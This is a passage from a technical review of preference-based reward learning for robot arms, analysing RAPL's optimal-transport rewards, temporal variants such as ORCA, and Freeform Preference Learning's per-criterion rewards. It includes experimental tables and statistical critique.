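Of 20 rankings, only about six for the bag and two for the cup would be useful. Triplets with one good grip could even be harmful, because training pulls a bad grip towards the good anchor for reasons the user doesn't care about. Direct reward prediction would learn from those triplets too, because it also compares the good grip with each bad one. RAPL still improved both grips with 20 rankings, so the real rankings were probably more informative than this simple model implies. The user may have had finer preferences, for example between a light squeeze and a hard one. The share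 of useful rankings is highest, at 44%, when two-thirds of the videos are good, which is another reason to demonstrate the preferred grip first.

The user must also be able to put three videos in one consistent order. Rajaram and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people's preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A forced ranking hides this conflict. It also hides the conflict when a user has several criteria and no settled way of trading them off, because it records only how the user weighed them that day.

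*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses transport, but to generate more preference labels from a few comparisons. It leaves its pretrained video encoder unchanged and matches unlabelled clips to clips from about ten labelled comparisons. For example, if the user preferred an edge grip to a squeeze, the transport plan might match new clip X to the edge grip with weight 0.4 and to the squeeze with 0.1, and clip Y the other way round. The score in favour of X is then (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.25 = 0.6, where 0.25 is the largest possible value of the numerator. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method labels X as preferred to Y. It then trains an ordinary reward model on thousands of such labels. This needs no preferred demonstration and lets the reward model learn what makes clips bad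 as well as good. But it depends on a generic encoder already separating edge grips from squeezes, whereas RAPL uses its comparisons to train the encoder to do this.

### Preferences that frame matching can't express

Optimal transport treats a video as an unordered collection of frames. Fu and colleagues give an example with two states. The demonstration stays in the first state for two frames and then moves to the second, while the robot starts in the first state, moves to the second and returns. Both videos contain the first state twice and the second once, so the distance between them is 0.

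This problem doesn't affect many preferences about order, because the order changes what the frames show. If the robot puts the can away before the bread, some frames show the can in its box and the bread still outside, and no frame of the preferred video matches them. The problem arises when the frames look the same in either order, as with the spoon that stirs both a salad and raw egg. If the egg leaves no visible trace, stirring it first gives the same set of frames and the same return as stirring the salad first. Training the encoder on more rankings won't help as long as it embeds each frame separately.

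One remedy, used in Fu and colleagues' TemporalOT, is to let a frame match only frames within a few time steps of its own position. TemporalOT also compares short runs of frames instead of single ones. In their two-state example, a window of zero steps would catch the mistake, but a window of one step would still let the last two frames swap places. Comparing runs of frames might catch the mistake even then. With two demonstration videos per task, TemporalOT averaged a 61% success rate on nine simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 36% for the better of two plain transport rewards.

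The window assumes that the robot and the demonstrator move at about the same speed. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption with a reward called ORCA. ORCA turns the distance between rollout frame t and demonstration frame j into a probability, P(t, j) = exp(−λ × distance), that the robot has reached that point of the demonstration. C(t, j) then measures how well the robot has covered the first j frames in order by time t. It is the larger of C(t − 1, j), the coverage a step earlier, which preserves what the robot has already achieved, and P(t, j) × C(t, j − 1), which gives credit for frame j only to the extent that the robot has covered the frames before it. The reward at time t is C(t, J − 1) × P(t, J), where J is the demonstration's last frame. For the spoon, let the demonstration be "salad, egg" and let P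 be 1 for a matching frame and 0 otherwise. A robot that stirs the salad first earns 0 and then 1. If it starts with the egg, it earns 0 both times, since it hasn't covered the salad when it reaches the egg and has left the egg by the time it covers the salad.

On ten simulated tasks whose demonstrations suddenly sped up, policies trained with ORCA averaged 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT and 0.04 for plain transport. These tests, like Fu and colleagues', used a generic encoder and measured task completion, so they provide little evidence about preferences. But ORCA only needs a distance between frames, and an encoder aligned with a user's rankings could supply one.

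Matching a demonstration video also doesn't reward a robot for working faster than the demonstrator. If the robot does everything at half the demonstrator's pace and its video has twice as many frames, each demonstration frame matches two identical frames and the distance is still 0. If both videos must have the same length, a robot that finishes early and waits has more frames of the finished task than the demonstration does, so the reward penalises it for being quick. A user who wants the job done faster has to supply a faster demonstration of the same length.

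Brief events also count for little. In a 100-frame rollout, each frame has a weight of 0.01. If the gripper's fingers touch the toast for five frames at a cost of 1 each, and everything else matches, the distance is 0.05. Even if training raised the cost to its maximum of 2, the distance would be 0.1, and small differences in lighting or arm pose over the rest of the video could easily outweigh it. A squeeze that stays visible for 60 frames, at a cost of 1 each, gives a distance of 0.6. RAPL is therefore better suited to preferences about grips and formations, which stay visible for much of the video, than to preferences about brief contact with a bowl or an espresso machine.

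Finally, no rollout can score higher than a perfect copy of a preferred video. If every preferred video shows a path 20 centimetres from the espresso machine, a robot that keeps 40 centimetres away gets the same reward at best, and a lower one if the encoder represents that distance. The user might well prefer the 40-centimetre path, but would have to find or record a video of it before it could earn a higher reward.

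## How closely the aligned reward followed the true one in experiments

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL first in simulation, where they could compare its rewards with a formula for what the user wants, and later on a real robot arm with a real user. Their experiments test two claims: that training the encoder on comparisons gives a better reward than leaving it unchanged, and that RAPL uses comparisons more efficiently than direct reward prediction. The evidence for the first is stronger.

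### The simulated tasks

Two of the tasks take place in X-Magical, a flat toy world in which a simple shape pushes objects into a goal region. The avoiding task is the one with the off-limits zone. In the grouping task, the user wants two objects pushed to the goal together, and the true reward is

r = −(distance from the goal to the farther object) − (distance between the objects)

Suppose both objects start at a distance of 1.0 from the goal and 0.2 from each other.

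| Scene | Distances to goal | Gap between objects | Average distance to goal | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| One object delivered | 0 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Both pushed halfway | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

Delivering one object and pushing both halfway score the same on average distance, but this user is worse off after the first and better off after the second.

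The other two tasks use a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, at a table. One repeats the grouping task. The other, called clutter, has two rectangular blocks and four cubes in assorted colours, and the user wants only the blocks grouped. The true reward also subtracts a tenth of the total distance the cubes have moved. Colour doesn't matter, though one of the colours matches the goal region. The arm has to grasp one block and push the other with it, because its fingers can't push a block steadily.

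A simulated user ranked 150 triplets of videos by the true reward, without mistakes. RAPL and direct prediction both learned from these triplets by training only the last layer of the same pretrained image network. All policies received exact positions from the simulator instead of images and trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Differences in success should therefore come from the rewards. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the task with a high true reward.

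### A close race in the toy world

In X-Magical, policies trained with RAPL did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, succeeding in roughly 80% of attempts at avoiding and 60% at grouping. They also learned faster, reaching 70% success in the avoiding task after 10 rounds of training, compared with 100 for the true reward. Tian and colleagues also report 40% success after 100 rounds, compared with 150 for the true reward, presumably for grouping, though they name the avoiding task again.

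The true reward in both tasks depends only on where the objects are, so it stays constant until the robot touches one. RAPL's learned reward compares the robot's video with ten expert demonstrations, which also show the robot approaching the objects. This probably gives the policy useful guidance earlier, which would help explain why it learned faster with RAPL than with the true reward. If so, some of that advantage comes from the demonstrations and not from the preference comparisons.

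Here, direct prediction gave the example videos rewards close to RAPL's, though a little too high for some disliked behaviour. Its policies were less successful than RAPL's. Policies trained with the TCC reward did worse, as its high scores for disliked videos would suggest.

To test whether RAPL also works for a user who cares only about progress, Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference and compared RAPL, trained on 150 triplets, with a TCC reward trained on 500 demonstrations. The final success rates were similar, and RAPL's training was steadier. An engineer who used RAPL because they wrongly suspected further preferences would therefore lose little except the time spent on rankings.

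### Correlations on the simulated arm

For the arm, the researchers also applied RAPL's reward formula to encoders that had never learned from the user, which separates the encoder's effect from the formula's. The table gives each reward's Spearman correlation with the true reward, computed within each of 100 videos and then averaged. The last column is for a different arm, a Kuka, scored with rewards learned from Franka videos.

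| Reward | What the encoder learned from | Franka grouping | Franka clutter | Kuka grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | Photographs, then 150 triplets | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct prediction | Photographs, then 150 triplets | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet encoder | Photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M encoder | Video of people, with descriptions | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| MVP encoder | Filling in hidden parts of video frames | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
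| MVP encoder, tuned | The same, then images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The ImageNet row is the most useful comparison because RAPL starts from an ImageNet-trained encoder and uses the same reward formula. Training on the triplets raised the correlation in the grouping task from −0.09 to 0.59. The formula and the demonstrations can't explain that difference, because they were the same for both rewards.

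The MVP encoder may have failed because it learned by reconstructing missing pixels, which requires representing everything in the picture, including whatever the user doesn't care about. Tuning it on images of the task helped only slightly, since those images contain no information about preferences.

Direct prediction did much better than the unaligned encoders, so it had learned something about what the user wanted. But its correlation with the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.26 when the table was cluttered, while RAPL's stayed about the same. This difference would make sense if direct prediction had picked up irrelevant features, although two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

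### What the correlations leave open

The table omits TCC, which is a serious gap. TCC's reward tracks progress, so it is the natural baseline for a method meant to capture more than progress, and it could score quite well on this measure. In the five-frame example with the off-limits zone, a pure progress reward had a correlation of 0.7 even though it missed the user's only objection. Without TCC's score, it's hard to tell how much of RAPL's 0.59 comes from tracking progress.

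The contrast with TCC rests on plotted examples and on the success of trained policies. For one set of videos, Tian and colleagues plot the transport plans that match an expert's frames to those of another video. With RAPL's encoder, the plan for a preferred video has sharp peaks along the diagonal, so each frame matches its counterpart, while the plan for a disliked video is nearly uniform. With the TCC encoder, both plans have blurred peaks, which suggests that it doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of behaviour. The plots illustrate the difference convincingly but cover only a few videos.

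There is also a problem with computing the correlation inside each video. It tests whether the reward rises and falls at the right moments, but not whether one video scores higher than another. In this invented example, the learned reward puts the frames of both videos in exactly the right order:

| Video | True rewards | True return | Learned rewards | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects pushed together | −3, −2, −1 | −6 | −5, −4, −3 | −12 |
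| Objects pushed one at a time | −5, −4, −3 | −12 | −3, −2, −1 | −6 |

The correlation is 1 for each video, yet the learned reward is higher for the wrong video. Reinforcement learning would then favour pushing the objects one at a time.

The same measure can also underrate RAPL. A robot that copied a preferred video perfectly would receive a reward of 0 for every frame under RAPL's formula, while its true reward would rise as the objects neared the goal. The correlation would then be undefined, because RAPL's reward would be constant. In practice, RAPL's rewards do rise during preferred videos, perhaps because attempts start from different positions and end in similar ones. Still, even a perfectly aligned encoder might not reach a correlation of 1, and a reward that predicts each frame's value directly doesn't have this problem.

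Tian and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RAPL, use a different test in a later position paper (2026). They add up each rollout's rewards and check whether the totals rank rollouts as people do. They apply this test to three general-purpose reward models but not to RAPL.

### Policies trained on the rewards

Training a policy partially tests whether a reward ranks whole attempts correctly, because the policy learns to do whatever earns a higher return. Policies trained with RAPL succeeded in about 70% of attempts at the Franka grouping task and about 65% in clutter, both close to the results with the true reward. No other learned reward led to much more than 10% success in either task.

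In the grouping task, one of the rewards that failed combined a TCC encoder with RAPL's reward formula. Tian and colleagues explain that this reward encouraged the robot when it happened to push one object towards the goal, because the scene then looked more like the goal image. The first paper's clutter experiment doesn't include a TCC encoder, so the evidence comparing RAPL with a progress-trained encoder on the robot arm comes mainly from one task.

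Direct prediction failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because the reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't improve the policy. The researchers checked this by plotting the reward that the policy earned from the learned model alongside its true success. After 350 rounds of training, the policy was earning a high learned reward, but its true success rate was still near zero. Tien and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments with the reaching and feeding robots.

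Doubling direct prediction's data to 300 triplets improved its policy slightly. Tian and colleagues write that RAPL still outperformed it "by 75%" with half the data. RAPL's success rate was 70%, so direct prediction's was about 18% if "by 75%" means 75% lower than RAPL's, or 40% if it means RAPL's was 75% higher. The lower figure fits better with a slight improvement, since direct prediction had succeeded 10% of the time or less before its data was doubled.

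The researchers also trained RAPL on fewer triplets:

| Triplets | Policy success | Gain over the row above, per extra triplet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | – |
| 50 | 58% | 0.52 points |
| 100 | 65% | 0.14 points |
| 150 | 70% | 0.10 points |

RAPL did better with 25 triplets than direct prediction did with 300, whichever reading of "75%" is right. Most of the benefit came from the first 25 triplets. Success was at most 10% with an unaligned ImageNet encoder, so those triplets added at least 35 percentage points, and the next 125 added 25.

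This is strong evidence that a few comparisons can improve an encoder, but it's a less fair test against direct prediction, because RAPL also has ten preferred demonstrations. Direct prediction could have used them too. For example, if each demonstration is better than 90 ordinary recordings, the ten yield 900 extra comparisons with no further questions to the user. Since RAPL takes its preferred videos from the ranked ones, direct prediction may already have trained on some of them, but the rankings wouldn't show that they were good in absolute terms.

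Two experiments would help settle the matter. One would train the direct-prediction model on the same demonstrations, used as labelled examples. The other would train an ordinary reward model on top of RAPL's trained encoder. If that model did as well as RAPL, the benefit would come from the encoder, and the transport reward would be optional.

### Where the encoders look

To see which parts of an image influence an embedding, Tian and colleagues use a convenient property of their network. Before its last layer, the network represents an image as a grid of N feature lists, F₁ to F_N, one for each region. It averages these lists and multiplies the result by the last layer's weights, W. Because both steps are linear, their order doesn't matter:

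W × (F₁ + … + F_N) / N = (WF₁ + … + WF_N) / N

So WFᵢ is region i's contribution to the embedding, apart from the constant N. The researchers average the numbers in each contribution and colour the region by that average.

In the Franka task, RAPL's maps are bright over the objects, where the gripper touches them, and over the goal region, and darker over most of the arm. With 150 triplets, direct prediction's maps are bright over the arm and the background. With 300, they shift somewhat towards the objects but remain bright over the arm. This fits the idea that direct prediction had learned accidental features, and that more triplets were slowly correcting it.

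The maps are weaker evidence than the policy results. Each shows only a couple of images, and averaging can hide a region's influence. A region that adds 3 to one number in the embedding and subtracts 3 from another has an average contribution of 0, even though it changes the embedding a lot. The maps also can't show whether the reward rises or falls when an object moves.

### Moving the reward to another robot

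An engineer may want to train one robot using people's rankings of videos of another. RAPL can compute rewards without a record of the robot's actions, so it can score any robot that a camera can film. The scores are less likely to remain sensible the more the encoder relies on the robot's appearance.

In X-Magical, Tian and colleagues trained the rewards on videos of a short stick, then used those rewards to train a gripper to avoid the zone and a medium-length stick to group objects. RAPL's policies again did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the other learned rewards had little or no success.

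Success at grouping rose from about 60% to about 80% when the robot's body changed from the short stick to the medium one. The short stick is so small that objects easily slip apart as it pushes them. A longer stick should do better if the reward depends on the objects' behaviour and not the stick's, so the improvement suggests that RAPL had learned something about grouping itself.

For the arms, the researchers trained the rewards on the Franka and used them on the Kuka without further comparisons. RAPL's policy again came close to one trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the other rewards rarely succeeded. In the plotted example, the transport plan matched a preferred Kuka video frame by frame to an expert video of the Franka, so nobody had to record an ideal Kuka video first.

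RAPL's transfer to the new arm looks less distinctive when judged by correlation with the true reward. RAPL's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.47 and direct prediction's from 0.38 to 0.31, so each lost about a fifth. RAPL's reward was better on the new arm mainly because it was already better on the original one. Both arms also did the same task in the same simulated scene, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new kitchen or camera angle.

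### Cups, forks and chip bags

In the hardware study, Tian and colleagues used a real Franka arm and the user's preferences about cups, forks and chip bags. For the fork, the user wanted the robot to grip it by the handle and release it gently.

RAPL learned a reward for each task from the user's 20 rankings and used it to produce 200 synthetic ones. The researchers then adjusted the policy on the synthetic rankings using direct preference optimisation, which trains on rankings without reinforcement learning. They repeated the procedure with other rewards, including direct prediction trained on the same 20 rankings and, separately, on 60. They also trained a policy on 100 rankings they had made by hand.

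The researchers tested each policy in 15 random arrangements of the scene. The table gives the share of results the user graded as good, and the last column gives averages calculated from the published scores.

| Source of the policy's rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 100 made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL, from 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
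| Direct prediction, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct prediction, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| TCC encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| MVP encoder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| R3M encoder | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

RAPL matched the handmade rankings on average with a fifth of the human answers. Direct prediction with 20 rankings had no success overall, and R3M made the chip-bag policy worse.

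Fifteen attempts leave wide margins of error, however. A policy that satisfies the user exactly half the time will score anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73 in about 96% of such tests, so a 0.4 and a 0.7 could easily come from equally good policies. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as the one between RAPL and the starting policy on the cup would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the two were equally good. For the bag the figure is between 14% and 27%, and for the fork between 13% and 25%. (The scores are rounded, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

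The evidence is stronger when the tasks are combined. RAPL's policies satisfied the user in 29 to 31 of 45 attempts, compared with 12 for the starting policies, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. But direct prediction with 60 rankings succeeded in 22 or 23, which isn't clearly worse than RAPL. The study therefore supports the claim that RAPL can improve a policy with 20 rankings more strongly than the claim that it beats direct prediction with three times as many.

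On the fork task, RAPL trailed the handmade rankings by 0.2, or two to four attempts. This could also be chance. If the gap is real, one possible reason is that the user judged both the grip and how the robot let go. Dropping the fork takes only a few frames, and optimal transport gives brief events little weight.

The chip bag result fits poorly with the argument that an encoder trained on progress can't capture such preferences. TCC scored 0.6 and RAPL 0.7, a difference of one or two attempts. Progress alone gives no reason to prefer gripping the bag by its edge, but the reward also compares each rollout with a preferred video, and the TCC encoder may have kept enough information about the arm's pose to tell the grips apart. TCC did much worse than RAPL on the cup and the fork.

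The scoring method may also exaggerate changes in a policy. In each arrangement, the robot sampled 100 motion plans, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely type. If edge grips rose from 45% of the plans to 55%, and the rest were squeezes, the robot would switch from always squeezing to always holding the edge. This is reasonable for running a robot, but the scores don't measure the share of good plans in the policy.

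The 100 handmade rankings aren't an upper limit, since RAPL's policy trained on 200. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the synthetic rankings agreed with the user, which would have tested the reward more directly. They also didn't train a policy on the user's 20 rankings alone, so it's unclear how much the reward model added to them. They mention no precaution to keep the user from knowing which policy was running.

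### Replications and later comparisons

There seems to be no independent replication of RAPL. The closest is a test by Huey and colleagues, who compared ORCA with a plain transport reward and cited the first RAPL paper for that reward. But the reward uses an off-the-shelf encoder and no user comparisons, so its poor result is not evidence about how an aligned reward would perform.

Newer encoders may not need aligning. Luu and colleagues report effective policies with an unchanged video encoder trained on a large amount of video. This encoder embeds whole clips, so it can represent motion, whereas the encoders in Tian and colleagues' tests embed single images. However, the simulated answers in Luu and colleagues' experiments came from the benchmarks' standard rewards for locomotion and manipulation, not from a user with particular preferences about how to do the task.

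*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a user repeatedly pick the best of a robot's latest attempts and trains the policy on those choices without a reward model. After 150 judged attempts, a real arm lifted an object 19.8 centimetres, up from 10.7. The baselines do not include RAPL, but they do include FDPP, which learns a reward from preferences and then applies reinforcement learning. On one of three simulated tasks that required behaviour outside the starting policy's usual range, FDPP produced a larger change and a higher success rate than PrefPI, but it needed about twice as many robot attempts.

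## Learning a separate reward for each criterion a user names

The reward models described so far give each rollout a single score. This is a problem when two rollouts are good in different ways, as in Torne and colleagues' two attempts at serving toast. In the invented scores below, clean handling and a secure hold are each worth 2 points.

| Rollout | Hygiene | Secure hold | Total, equal weights | Total, hygiene counts double |
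|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatula, toast dropped | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fingers, toast kept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user who weights the criteria equally picks each rollout half the time, while one who counts hygiene double picks the spatula 88% of the time. If the user's weights shift between sessions, their answers will conflict. But if the question is only which robot was more hygienic, the spatula's unweighted 2-point lead on hygiene means the user picks it 88% of the time, however much they value a secure hold.

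In ReCouPLe, Hwang and colleagues ask users for the reason behind a choice. This helps the model find the feature that drove the choice, but the model still learns a single reward with the user's trade-offs built in. Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), which Torne and colleagues published in June 2026, learns a separate reward for each criterion, and the trade-offs between them are set when the robot runs.

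### From named criteria to a policy

Annotators watched two rollouts side by side. In the toast task, they first typed the criteria they cared about, then said for each one which rollout was better or whether the two were equivalent. For setting a table and putting a cube in a bowl, the researchers chose the criteria in advance. For the fourth task, folding shorts, they describe the criteria in one place as typed by annotators and in another as chosen in advance.

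For the toast task, annotators made 1,477 comparisons across 295 pairs of rollouts, about five per pair, using 41 different labels. Many of the labels are synonyms, such as "plating quality" and "quality of plating", so the annotators had far fewer than 41 distinct concerns. Torne and colleagues group the labels into six topics, and three of these (plating quality, hygiene and speed) account for 855 of the 1,440 mentions they count.

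Collecting labels this way was about 1.85 times as fast per label as asking for one overall preference, because people watch each pair once and answer several questions about it. A pair with five answers would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one.

The reward model is a VLM with about four billion parameters. Its input is a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" and images from two cameras. It outputs a score r for each sampled moment, based on the images up to that moment, and the scores add up to the rollout's return on that criterion:

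R(rollout, criterion) = Σₜ r(images up to t, criterion)

If rollout A beat rollout B on criterion c, the loss is the one for direct reward prediction, with the criterion as an extra input:

log[1 + exp(−(R(A, c) − R(B, c)))]

One network serves all the criteria, so comparisons about "cleanliness" can also improve its scores for "hygiene".

Two details of the training could let errors through. Torne and colleagues discard an answer when the annotator calls the rollouts equivalent on a criterion, but these ties would help the model distinguish hygiene from traits that accompany it, such as slowness. The model's input also covers only 20 moments of each toast rollout, 20 frames apart. If the fingers touch the toast for five frames, the chance that a sampled image shows it is only one in four.

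To train the policy, the researchers score every recorded rollout on the selected criteria and standardise the results:

z = (R − mean) / standard deviation

They round these numbers and add them to the robot's written instruction, for example "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1". The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions given those numbers. With K criteria, the objective is to maximise

Σ log π(aₜ | images at t, instruction, z₁, …, z_K)

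over all rollouts and moments, where aₜ is the recorded action. (The real robot's policy uses a training loss that approximates this.) At run time, someone writes in the scores they want, usually high ones.

A policy of this kind is called reward-conditioned. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), an early paper on the idea, points out that any rollout is a perfect example of how to get the score it received. Even a rollout in which the robot handles the toast with its fingers shows the policy what to do when asked for a hygiene score of −2.1. Training can therefore use every recording. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward, so standardising the scores also gives the requested score a meaning. A score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average recording.

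The robot then records new rollouts with the improved policy, and the annotators compare those. In the shorts task, they initially focused mostly on whether the robot made each fold. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

### Results on a real robot

Torne and colleagues ran about 20 rollouts per method on each of four tasks. The single-preference baselines used the same kind of policy as FPL, but with one reward for overall quality. One baseline had as many pairs as FPL, and the other had about as many labels, except in the shorts task, where matching the number of labels would have taken too long.

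| Method | Table setting | Toast | Shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful rollouts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| One overall preference, same pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| One overall preference, more labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
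| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's, which imitates successes and uses no preferences. The cube task inflates this gap. The instruction is only to put the cube in "the bowl", and the requested scores specify which of three bowls FPL should use. The other methods don't get this input, so they can't be expected to succeed much more than a third of the time. Without this task, FPL still leads imitating successes by 33 points.

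The toast task gives the clearest evidence that separate criteria help. FPL succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with 1,477 labels. The baseline with more labels succeeded in 2 of 20, although its 1,492 overall preferences would have taken nearly twice as long to collect. The shorts task gives weaker evidence. FPL succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and the same baseline in 6, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the policies were equally good.

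A single success rate doesn't show which of the user's criteria the robot satisfied. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure task success and preference following separately in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*. In their simulated tasks, a policy tuned without preference labels succeeded in 88.0% of attempts but followed the requested preference in only 59.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

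### What produced the gain

FPL differs from ordinary imitation in the feedback it uses and the way it turns scores into a policy. Torne and colleagues' simulated experiments help separate the effects of these two differences. In object rearrangement, the robot has to put the bread and then the can in their boxes without dropping either. In the square task, it has to put a nut on the right-hand peg, or on the left-hand one in the inverted version. Throughput is the number of successes per 300 time steps, so it reflects speed as well as success.

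| Method | Object rearrangement, success | Square, throughput | Inverted square, throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.14 |
| Imitating demonstrations and successes | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Conditioning on progress towards success | 0.17 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |
| FPL's reward, weighted regression | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
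| One overall preference, same pairs | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.01 |
| One overall preference, same number of labels | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| FPL | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 1.19 ± 0.01 | 1.24 ± 0.01 |

In object rearrangement, FPL reached 0.84, and training on a single overall preference with the same number of labels reached 0.79. Each method had only three training runs and their errors overlapped, so these results don't show that naming criteria helped. Changing how the policy used the reward made a far larger difference, since weighted regression with FPL's multi-criterion reward reached only 0.18.

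Weighted regression imitates every rollout but gives the better ones more influence. It may have failed here because a few recordings dominated the training. Each rollout's weight is the exponential of its combined score, so a rollout that scores 5 points higher counts 148 times as much. Merging the criteria into one number can't be the main reason it failed, because the single-preference policies also had only one number.

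Other experiments suggest that weighting doesn't always do so poorly. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared ways of using quality scores for 5,000 demonstrations, and capped each moment's weight at 2. In tests of three robot models on 24 simulated tasks, adding a quality label for each whole demonstration to the instruction raised success by about 0.6, 3.7 and 2.1 percentage points over plain imitation. For π0.5, the model that Torne and colleagues tuned on their real robot, this kind of conditioning and weighting did about equally well on average. For another model, X-VLA, discarding the worse half of the data beat conditioning in all four settings. The scores measured progress, not a user's criteria, but because the ranking of methods varied by model, the 0.18 may not be representative of weighted regression in general.

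On the real robot, the single-preference baselines also used conditioning, so the method of policy extraction can't explain their poor results. Separate criteria seem to matter there, most clearly for the toast. We can't tell why from the simulations, because their networks received exact object positions instead of images and had a separate output for each criterion instead of taking its name as input.

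Torne and colleagues choose the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they do not report that accuracy in their results or appendix. They plot the rewards for one table-setting rollout. The criterion scores change around the relevant events, such as placing the cup, but the overall reward jumps near the end, when no important step is taking place. One plot is weak evidence of the reward's accuracy, and a policy could succeed even with a rather inaccurate reward if the scores still sort the recordings usefully.

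### Requesting different behaviour at run time

A reward-conditioned policy can change its behaviour without further training because it has learned from low-scoring rollouts as well as high-scoring ones. A user who wants the cube in the orange bowl requests an orange-bowl score of 2.0 and low scores for the other two. A user who wants a less formal table can request a lower formality score.

In the square task, FPL combined speed with use of the right peg, which no demonstration did. The left-peg demonstrations included fast and slow ones, but the right-peg demonstrations were all slow. When asked for both speed and the right peg, FPL took about 253 time steps on average, fewer than any right-peg demonstration. Policies trained on one overall preference took more than 390.

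Torne and colleagues also claim that only FPL could switch pegs on request, but their detailed results don't support this. The single-preference policies did poorly on speed, but they put the nut on the left peg in 96% to 97% of attempts in the inverted task, perhaps because asking for a low overall score amounted to asking for the left peg.

A robot can also follow a user's criteria without a learned reward. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) labels the training data with each episode's length, a quality grade from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment. People supply the grades and mark the mistakes. At run time, the prompt can then specify a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. This is simpler than FPL, but it only covers criteria labeled throughout the training data.

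Hong and colleagues reduce the labelling by training a recogniser on tasks that already have labels, such as whether the robot grasped an object low or high, and using it to label demonstrations of a new task. Its labels were correct 96.4% of the time. With a policy tuned on these labels, real robots followed the requested preference in 92.5% of attempts, compared with 52.5% without the labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the policy needs labels that match what the robot did. FPL doesn't yet offer this kind of transfer, and its policy accepts only the criteria it was trained with.

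### Requests that the robot can't meet

If a user asks for the highest score on every criterion, few or no rollouts will match. If scores on five criteria were independent and followed a bell curve, only about one rollout in 10,000 would be more than one standard deviation above average on all five, so the 276 demonstrations and rollouts in the toast data would probably include none. Scores on some criteria do tend to rise together, but others, such as speed and care, conflict, which makes rollouts that excel at both even rarer.

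Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, point out that when criteria compete, the maximum score on all of them is a combination that is absent from the policy's training data and may be impossible. They record which weighting of the criteria produced each rollout, learn which scores go with each weighting, and request the scores that match the weighting they want. FPL's recordings don't include weightings, and Torne and colleagues list the choice of scores as an unsolved problem. A user could instead pick a recorded rollout they like and request its scores, which the robot has achieved at least once.

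A policy asked for a high reward may do badly even if some recordings earned that reward. Suppose one way of serving toast reliably earns 0.9, while flicking it onto the plate earns 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Every recording that earned exactly 1 shows a flick, so a policy asked for 1 learns to flick and earns 0.1 on average. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues use an example of this form in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) to show that conditioning on a high return can favour luck over reliability. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), other researchers have found the same weakness.

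Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a limit on how far a policy's expected return can fall short of the request, given unlimited data:

shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, α is the smallest share of recordings from any starting state that achieve the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If each action always has the same result in a given state and some recordings achieve the requested return, ε is 0 and the shortfall disappears, but a robot's grasps are never that predictable. FPL's fast placements on the right peg show that a network can sometimes go beyond its recordings, but this guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

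### Fixed criteria with learned weights

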